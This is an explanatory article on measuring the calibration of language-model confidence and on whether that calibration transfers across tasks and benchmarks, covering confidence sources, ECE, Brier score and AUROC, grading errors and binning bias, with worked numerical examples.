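# Does the Calibration of Language-Model Confidence Transfer Between Tasks?

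## Confidence, calibration and three meanings of transfer

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days for which it gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. The same idea applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when each answer comes with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that is meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. A calibrated model gets about 70 per cent of its answers right when its confidence is 0.7, about 90 per cent when it is 0.9, and so on for other levels of confidence.

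Researchers measure calibration on particular sets of questions, such as quiz trivia or school mathematics, but people use the same models for legal questions, programming and many other tasks. The problem of transfer is whether calibration found or taught on one task holds on another. This problem is hard to define, partly because a confidence can come from half a dozen sources and partly because "transfer" has more than one meaning.

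### Where a confidence comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and computes new probabilities for the next position. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer should follow, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin".

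These numbers describe which words are likely to follow, not which statements are true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word fits naturally after the ones before it. Researchers therefore need a procedure to turn the model's output into a confidence in the answer, and they use six main ones.

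The simplest confidence measure for multiple-choice questions is the probability of the answer token. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) ended each prompt with "Answer:" and measured the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. This works well only if the prompt lists the options. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that without them, the probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

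The probability of a longer answer, called its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the textbook illustration, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each further token shrinks the product, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths by the geometric mean per token (here 0.58), as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). The wording of an answer still affects its probability. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the correct answer, "devoted", and 0.94 to its paraphrase, "dedicated".

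Agreement among samples measures confidence without token probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked each question 100 times and compared the answers by string matching, which treats "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" as different answers. Confidence calculated after grouping the samples by meaning is called semantic confidence.

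A model can also grade an answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed their models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of the token "True", which they called P(True).

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to predict whether an answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses probes, and Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor that estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers must fit a probe on labelled answers from some task before it can produce a confidence estimate, so using it on any other task raises the question of transfer.

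Finally, stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the kind of confidence ordinary users see. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, which covered models up to GPT-4, the figures fell mostly between 80 and 100 per cent and came in multiples of five, much as they do when people say how sure they are.

The source of a confidence score matters because a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another. When Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, but its stated confidence on the same benchmark was well above its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore ask that every evaluation name the signal it tests.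 If a transfer study uses letter probabilities on one benchmark and sample counts on another, it changes both the task and the measure, so a difference in calibration could come from either.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 35 of those are correct.

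Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Both are 0.75 here, so overconfidence is 0. But the model's confidence is too high in the upper group, where accuracy is 0.8, and too low in the lower group, where accuracy is 0.7, and the two errors cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) stops them from cancelling. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

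ECE = Σ (group size ÷ number of answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

In this example, that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.10. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the groups. It also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report overconfidence alongside it in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

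The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ number of answers) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

At 0.9 confidence, the 40 correct answers contribute 0.01 each and the 10 wrong ones 0.81 each. At 0.6, the 35 correct answers contribute 0.16 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 19.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.195, where lower is better.

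AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(correct answer ranks higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Pairing each of the 75 correct answers with each of the 25 wrong ones gives 1,875 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 600 pairs, and the two are tied in 925. Counting each tie as half gives (600 + 462.5) ÷ 1,875, or about 0.57. Random ordering would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

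No single one of these numbers will do, as becomes clear when the answers stay the same and only the confidences change:

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 in place of 0.9, and 0.7 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.57 |
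| 0.6 on every correct answer, 0.5 on every wrong one | −0.175 | 0.425 | 0.1825 | 1.00 |

A flat confidence of 0.75 has an ECE of zero when the model gets 75 per cent of answers right, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Both *CALIBER* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warn about this case. Its calibration would also transfer poorly, since on a task where the model gets 40 per cent right, the same flat 0.75 has an ECE of 0.35. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, with perfect separation and the best Brier score of the four, but by far the worst ECE.

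The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the original example, the calibration term is 0.01. Resolution, the credit for telling easier answers from harder ones, is 0.0025, and uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.1875. The score is 0.01 − 0.0025 + 0.1875 = 0.195, so nearly all of it comes from accuracy. On a task where the model gets 95 per cent right, the uncertainty term falls to 0.0475 even if calibration does not improve. Comparisons of Brier scores across tasks therefore have to account for differences in accuracy.

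AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. Some papers nevertheless use "calibration" to mean the ranking ability that AUROC measures, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) explicitly defines it this way. A result about calibration in that sense may have no bearing on whether answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80 per cent of the time.

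Accuracy is not a substitute for measuring calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### From weather forecasts to question answering

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. ECE became the usual measure in deep learning after work in 2017 on neural-network classifiers, which tended to be overconfident. Early results on language models were mixed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2020 finding that BERT and RoBERTa, models built to classify text, were well calibrated after training on the task at hand.

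Models that generate their answers looked less well calibrated. Jiang and colleagues tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA got 77 per cent right on a mixed group of multiple-choice datasets, with an ECE of 0.095. On the much harder questions that Hendrycks and colleagues had just published, it got 44 per cent right, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. For a question about which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, it put practically all its probability on respiration and none on the correct answer, photosynthesis. BART and GPT-2, two smaller models, were poorly calibrated too.

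If anything, the ECE figures in that paper understate the models' calibration error, because they cover every answer option and not just the chosen one. A model that put all its confidence on one of four options and was right 44 per cent of the time would have an ECE of 0.28 if every option counted, and 0.56 if only the chosen one did.

Within two years, however, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed lettered options. Researchers then turned to stated confidence because many commercial models didn't give outsiders token probabilities. Developers now publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that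 none reported calibration.

Six benchmarks recur in the research:

- TriviaQA tests recall of trivia, with questions that Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, took from quiz enthusiasts.
- SimpleQA, by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each, chosen because GPT-4 models tended to fail them; Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 and corrected faulty labels.
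- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps.
- MMLU, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- GPQA, described by Rein and Bowman (2023), in *GPQA*, has 448 graduate-level science questions on which skilled non-experts with web access reach only 34 per cent.
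- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception.

Several of these benchmarks have become easy, which affects measurements of calibration as well as rankings. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as a subset of 198 hard questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard now closed to new models, is 95.45 per cent. A model with that score gets about nine questions wrong, too few for a firm estimate of how well its confidence identifies errors.

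### What "transfer" can mean

In the simplest sense, calibration transfers if an unmodified model is equally calibrated on two tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues found early reason to doubt that it does, since GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points on some MMLU subjects. Michael and colleagues tested 11 newer models on six question sets and found overconfidence on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, but underconfidence on science trivia.

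Transfer can also mean fitting something on task A, such as a correction to the confidences or a predictor of correctness, and applying it on task B. The model's answers stay the same, and only the numbers attached to them change. Jiang and colleagues tried this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the options' probabilities by a constant and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A constant above 1 pulls extreme confidences towards the middle. They fitted a constant of 1.35 on one group of datasets. On other datasets, where the best value was 1.13, using this constant with their other methods turned overconfidence into underconfidence. The combined methods still cut ECE there from 0.095 to 0.044.

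A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in the other. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.1 too high throughout task A and 0.1 too low throughout task B. Its ECE is 0.10 on both, so by that measure it is equally calibrated on the two tasks. But subtracting 0.1 from its confidence removes the error on A and doubles it on B. A model whose confidence is 0.1 too high throughout both tasks is badly calibrated on both, but the same correction fixes both.

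The third meaning of transfer is that training on task A, or a decision rule set there, changes the model's behaviour on task B, either its confidence or its answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the effect of training with its method, CalibSFT, which teaches a model to state better-calibrated confidence. When stated confidence was averaged over samples that agreed on an answer, ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097 in-domain and from 0.305 to 0.182 out-of-domain. The improvement carried over, but the out-of-domain error after training was still slightly higher than the in-domain error before training.

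A confidence error on one benchmark can affect answers on another only through something that links the two, such as training or a shared rule for when to answer. A model with fixed parameters that receives each question in a fresh prompt carries nothing over from earlier questions. Wei and colleagues discuss a scoring scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −p for a wrong one. Under this scheme, answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds p ÷ (1 + p), which is 0.9 when p is 9. Suppose a developer finds that a model is underconfident on task A, where answers with confidence 0.8 are right 90 per cent of the time, and lowers the confidence threshold for answering to 0.8. If the model's confidence is accurate on task B, it will now answer questions there that it should skip, and each answer given at confidence 0.8 will lose one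 point on average.

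## Measuring calibration error on free-form answers

Checking a multiple-choice answer takes a single comparison. Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer options, and the same answer can be worded in dozens of ways. To measure calibration on such questions, a researcher generates answers, groups those with the same meaning, grades them, attaches a confidence to each, and compares confidence with accuracy. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a calibration error in the model, and if the mistake is larger on one benchmark than on another, it can also look like a failure of calibration to transfer.

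### Generating and grouping answers

Researchers must first decide how the model should answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, asked for one short sentence and used the most probable token at each step. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question from the model's own probabilities. They compared one-word answers, full sentences and answers with written-out reasoning.

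Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.2 and "Rome" with 0.1. The most probable wording has a probability of 0.4, but the three wordings that mean Paris total 0.9. If the model gets 90 per cent of such questions right, a researcher who takes the probability of the top wording as its confidence will find it underconfident by 0.5, while one who adds up the wordings with the same meaning will find no calibration error.

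Nakkiran and colleagues deal with this through what they call a collapsing function, which maps every wording to a class of answers. In practice this is a second language model with instructions to reduce each answer to a short standard form. The probability of a class is then a sum:

P(class) = Σ P(wording), over all wordings that the function maps to the class

The share of sampled answers in each class estimates this probability. The largest share is the semantic confidence, and the prediction counts as correct if the class with that share matches the reference answer. Santilli and colleagues describe another way to group answers, in which a model trained to recognise entailment puts two answers together if each implies the other.

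Either kind of grouping can fail. If seven of ten samples name Charles Darwin and three name his grandfather Erasmus, a function that looks only at the surname gives a confidence of 1.0 instead of 0.7. A function that is too strict splits one meaning into several groups and makes confidence too low. Sentences can vary in more ways than single words, so the size of this error can change with the style of answer a benchmark requires.

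### Grading correctness

The oldest graders compare strings. Requiring an exact match is too strict for sentences, so many studies use ROUGE-L, a score first used for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score, F1, combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

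If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false answers, applies a common threshold of 0.3, so this correct answer would count as wrong. The wrong answer "19 March 1849" would pass against the reference "19 March 1848", with an F1 of 0.67.

In the study, three people graded 200 answers from a small Mistral model. Agreement with the human grades was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini, a model judge instructed to assess meaning. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so the figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L errs on ordinary answers. They still show that people tend to side with GPT-4o-mini over ROUGE-L.

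The choice of grader greatly changed the measured quality of confidence for one model but barely changed it for another. One confidence signal in the study was perplexity, which is high when the model found its own tokens improbable. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L as the grader and 0.584 with the model judge. The study reports this as a drop of 45.9 per cent, but it divides by the lower figure; relative to the higher figure, the drop is 31 per cent. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the two graders gave 0.516 and 0.500. With ROUGE-L, perplexity seems to work on NQ-Open but fail on SQuAD, whereas with the model judge it seems weak on both. For a Llama model of similar size, the AUROC on NQ-Open fell only from 0.709 to 0.700.

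Answer length explains part of the problem. Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders with eight confidence measures, four models and four datasets. Sequence probability and the ROUGE-L score against a short reference both fall as an answer gets longer, so they are correlated even where neither tracks correctness. Answer length alone, used as a confidence measure, did well under graders that count shared words but came last under model judges. The researchers also collected four human grades for each of 450 answers, and model judges agreed most closely with those grades.

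Their mathematical argument separates harmless grading errors from harmful ones. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the confidence, their expression simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If grading errors are unrelated to confidence, the AUROC of every confidence measure shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the measures keep their ranking as long as a + b exceeds 1. If the errors correlate with confidence, as they do because both vary with answer length, some measures score too high and others too low, and the ranking can change.

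That result applies to AUROC; ECE is more sensitive to grading errors, and even random ones distort it. Suppose a grader misgrades a random 10 per cent of answers. Of the answers that a perfectly calibrated model gives with confidence 0.9, the grader marks a fraction 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 as correct, so the model looks overconfident by 0.08. At confidence 0.5, the errors cancel and the model looks calibrated.

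*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three things that bias model judges when they choose between two answers: the order of the answers, their length, and whether they come from the judge's own model family. It treats each bias as the judge's calibration error on an identifiable group of answers and corrects the judge's confidence accordingly. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model both to grade answers and to produce the confidence, because its errors in the two roles are likely to coincide.

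Even a judge with fixed error rates distorts measured accuracy differently on easy and hard benchmarks. Suppose it marks 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones as correct. On a hard benchmark where the model's true accuracy is 0.4, the measured accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44. On an easy one where the true accuracy is 0.9, it is 0.865. A model whose mean confidence equals its true accuracy on both will look underconfident by 0.04 on the hard benchmark and overconfident by 0.035 on the easy one.

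A researcher who knows the two rates can undo this:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10)

The rates have to come from a sample with human grades, and reusing them for another model or benchmark can mislead. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when one correction is applied to two models that the judge doesn't grade equally well, the corrected comparison can favour the wrong model and still appear statistically significant. This happened in a case study on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The same reasoning applies to two benchmarks, since a judge may grade trivia well and physics poorly. The corrected estimate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) stays unbiased when the human-graded questions differ from the test questions, under a mild assumption about the judge, but checking that assumption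 on a new benchmark requires human grades from that benchmark. Leaving out the correction is worse. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which estimates how often one model's answers beat another's, 90 per cent confidence intervals from raw judgments never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

### Attaching confidence to an answer

Using sequence probability as the confidence score can make measured calibration depend on answer length. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.86 and a twelve-token answer has 0.54. Suppose the model gets 86 per cent right at both lengths. Its short answers are calibrated, but its long ones look underconfident by 0.32. The geometric mean per token is 0.95 for both, which makes the model look overconfident by 0.09 at both lengths. This mean can still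 be useful for ranking answers, but it may not match the probability that an answer is right.

Option letters avoid the length problem, but their probabilities may not apply to the answer that the model writes. The probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position describe the answer that the model would give if it had to start with a letter. A chat model may instead start with "Sure" or decline to answer, and may then settle on a different option. The letter probability is then a confidence in an answer that the user never sees. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written answer for six chat models. On MMLU, the two differed for 9.0 per cent of questions with Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4 per cent with the smallest Llama 2 model. That Llama model scored 41.0 per cent by its written answers and 34.9 per cent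 by first letters. These models are old, and the mismatch was already much less common in the larger ones.

Identifying the chosen option from the text can also be hard. On survey questions, which Wang and colleagues also used, string matching identified it in only 55 per cent of responses, while a small model they trained for the purpose identified it in 99 per cent.

Whatever its source, a confidence should not depend on irrelevant wording. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with ten confidence measures, 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They defined three properties:

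- Robustness concerns the prompt. The researchers gave the model ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", kept the cases where the answer had the same meaning, and took the standard deviation of the confidences. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
- Stability applies the same formula to sampled answers that share a meaning, with the prompt fixed.
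- Sensitivity is how much more the confidences differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the ten measures and stability from 0.92 to 1.00. Even a robustness of 0.95 means the confidence typically moves by 0.05 when only the instruction changes, which is as large as many of the differences in ECE that papers report. Sensitivity was low, between 0.00 and 0.21. For stated confidence it was 0.03, so the models stated nearly the same confidence whichever answer they gave.

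Robustness to rewording is also a poor guide to whether calibration transfers to another task. Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. Its ECE was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. The models gave nearly the same confidences under every version of the prompt, but on PopQA those confidences were far from their accuracy.

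The predictor that estimates from the question alone whether the model will succeed had a sensitivity of 0.00 on both sets, because it is not given the answer. It was still among the better-calibrated measures, with an ECE of 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA. Xia and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which each question has its own chance of a correct answer, with these chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a predictor outputs exactly that chance for every answer to the question. Although this predictor does not use the answer's content, it reaches an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

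### One answer or the success rate

Xia and colleagues treat such a predictor as a warning, because a user can't rely on it to choose between two conflicting answers. For other purposes, it is what one would want. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates two targets for confidence. Response calibration compares confidence with whether a particular answer is correct. Capability calibration compares it with the model's success rate on the question, meaning the share of correct answers across repeated samples.

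Let s be the confidence, C the outcome for one sampled answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and μ the success rate. The response loss is (s − C)² and the capability loss is (s − μ)². To connect them, write the error on one answer as two parts:

s − C = (s − μ) + (μ − C)

Squaring this and averaging over the answers that the model might give (E stands for that average) yields three terms:

E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + 2(s − μ) × E[μ − C] + E[(μ − C)²]

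The middle term is zero, because C is μ on average. The last term is the variance of a quantity that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, which is μ(1 − μ). So, for each question:

expected response loss = capability loss + μ(1 − μ)

Averaging over all questions gives the theorem of Yang and colleagues. If the success rate and the confidence are both 0.7, the capability loss is 0. The response loss is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Since the confidence matches the success rate, the 0.21 comes entirely from the randomness of the answer.

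The theorem also explains the Brier score in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. Their predictor has a capability loss of zero, and μ(1 − μ) averages 1/6, or about 0.17, when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The derivation assumes that the confidence is the same for every answer to a question. A perfect checker breaks this assumption because it reads each answer and reports 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its response loss is 0, and on a question with a success rate of 0.7 its average capability loss is 0.21, the reverse of the earlier case. The appropriate target depends on the use. Someone who has a single answer needs response calibration, while a company deciding how many attempts to make at a problem needs the success rate.

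Yang and colleagues illustrate the second use by predicting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the success rate is μ, that chance is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. When they predicted it for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 500 competition mathematics problems from the correctness of a single answer, the mean squared error rose from 0.035 for one attempt to 0.080 for 64. Predictions from measured success rates were almost exact, as expected by construction. A more informative test used a probe trained to estimate the success rate from the model's activations before it answers. The error of the probe-based predictions fell from 0.037 to 0.015 over the same range.

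Semantic confidence is a third quantity, easily confused with the success rate. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, its semantic confidence is 0.7, its majority answer is wrong and its success rate is 0.3. In a semantically calibrated model, majority answers with a share of 0.7 are right on 70 per cent of the questions where they occur, but the share need not match the success rate on any single question.

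Measuring a success rate takes many answers. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 per question, which gives a margin of error of about 0.09 when the true rate is 0.7. The average success rate over a whole dataset hardly changed with the randomness of sampling. Noise in the estimate adds μ(1 − μ) ÷ k to the capability loss on average, where μ is the true rate and k is the number of samples. At a rate of 0.7, this adds 0.0021 with 100 samples and 0.21 with one sample, which is the whole gap between the two losses. A researcher can remove this term by subtracting m(1 − m) ÷ (k − 1) for each question, where m is the measured rate. Yang and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't change the ranking of confidence measures on a given benchmark. The correction varies across benchmarks, however, because m(1 − m) is largest for questions that the model gets right about half the time.

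### Estimating the gap from a limited sample

After grading the answers, researchers usually sort them into bins by confidence and compute ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show that the result can depend heavily on the number of bins. There are two equally likely cases, and the event happens in only one of them. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the forecasts are instead 0.499 for the case where the event doesn't happen and 0.501 for the case where it does. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0, but with an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is almost 0.5. The paper also cites two studies of real models in which the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

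A more common problem is noise, which makes ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, such a model might give 200 answers, split into ten bins of 20, with an expected accuracy near 0.7 in each bin. The observed accuracy in a bin will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 0.10. ECE averages the absolute values of these deviations, so they don't cancel. The average absolute deviation of a bell-shaped distribution is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the ECE will be about 0.08. With 200 answers per bin, it would be about 0.026. Halving the noise takes four times as many answers.

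Subtracting 0.08 from every result won't fix this, because the effect depends on how large the true error is. The same calculation for models that are too confident by a constant amount gives:

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 20 answers per bin | Expected ECE, 200 answers per bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.052 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.150 |

When the true gap is large, chance deviations up and down mostly cancel. The bias is therefore worst for the best-calibrated models, and on a small benchmark a perfectly calibrated model and a slightly overconfident one look almost alike. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so ten equal-sized bins hold about 20 each. The noise also depends on accuracy. For a calibrated model that gets 95 per cent right, it adds about 0.036 to the measured error instead of 0.08, so calibration can seem to improve just because the questions are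 easier.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of calibration error estimates in simulations that imitate image classifiers. With the standard 15 equal-width bins, perfectly calibrated models showed large errors on samples of 200. Bins with equal numbers of answers had less bias. Language models mostly state confidences between 80 and 100 per cent, so equal-width bins put most answers into two or three bins and leave a handful in each of the others. Equal-size bins are also awkward for stated confidence, because hundreds of answers may share the value 90 and a bin boundary may have to split them. It is simpler to group answers by stated value, as long as rare values are merged.

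That paper describes two further remedies. One is an older estimator that works out the bias within each bin and subtracts it. The other, called ECE-sweep, increases the number of equal-size bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The researchers then used the estimators to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Using ECE-sweep led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, compared with three for standard ECE. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also proposes a correction and notes that the overestimate may differ from model to model.

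Smooth ECE does without bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, average the differences between outcome and confidence over nearby confidences, with weights that fall off in a bell curve:

smooth ECE = ∫ |mean of K(t, confidence) × (outcome − confidence)| dt

Here t runs over all confidence levels from 0 to 1, and K is the weight that an answer gets at level t. The method sets the width of the bell curve equal to the resulting smooth ECE, so a larger error leads to more smoothing. Small changes in the confidences now cause only small changes in the result. In one example, the same data gave an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a smooth ECE of 0.138 ± 0.016. Nakkiran and colleagues used this measure for their language models. Smooth ECE still takes absolute values, so it doesn't remove sampling noise, and papers should report an interval with it. They should also specify which version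 they use, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a different measure of the same name with a fixed width of 0.01.

Noise in the outcomes doesn't bias the Brier score. Because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, it works best for comparing two confidence measures on the same answers. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration error together with sharpness, roughly how informative the confidences are, because a recalibration method can lower calibration error but also reduce sharpness.

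### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers split it into atomic claims, short statements that can be checked separately, such as where someone was born. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), each claim has its own confidence and a label of 1 or 0, so ECE, the Brier score and AUROC apply to claims as they do to short answers. Language models do the splitting and labelling. For *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), researchers generated 300 texts in each of eight categories, including biographies, cities and inventions. They rewrote the claims so that each made sense by itself, and GPT-4o labelled them. All the problems of model judges apply here too, and splitting adds another because a claim that loses its context may become false or impossible to check.

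*LoVeC* (2025) instead gives each sentence a confidence and compares it with a factuality score on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of unit makes a large difference to the measured error. For example, a sentence might have four claims, three of them true, and a confidence of 0.75. On the scale, its factuality score is 0.75, so the squared error is 0. If the sentence counts as correct only when every claim is true, its label is 0 and the squared error is 0.56. If each claim is scored separately with a confidence of 0.75, the mean squared error is 0.19.

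Pooling claims across texts gives long texts more weight. Suppose one text has 40 claims, 90 per cent of them true, another has 10 claims, half of them true, and the model assigns every claim a confidence of 0.8. Accuracy over all 50 claims is 0.82, so the model is slightly underconfident. If accuracy is instead calculated for each text and then averaged, it is 0.70, and the model is overconfident by 0.10.

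Claims from the same text are not independent either. A model that confuses a scientist with a namesake will get the birthplace, the university and the prizes all wrong. A hundred biographies with 30 claims each therefore contain much less information than 3,000 separate questions, and they give a noisier estimate of ECE. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole texts.

### Comparing two benchmarks

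Even with perfect grading, huge samples and the same confidence measure on both benchmarks, a researcher can't tell from the ECEs alone whether calibration transfers, because ECE also depends on how often the model uses each level of confidence.

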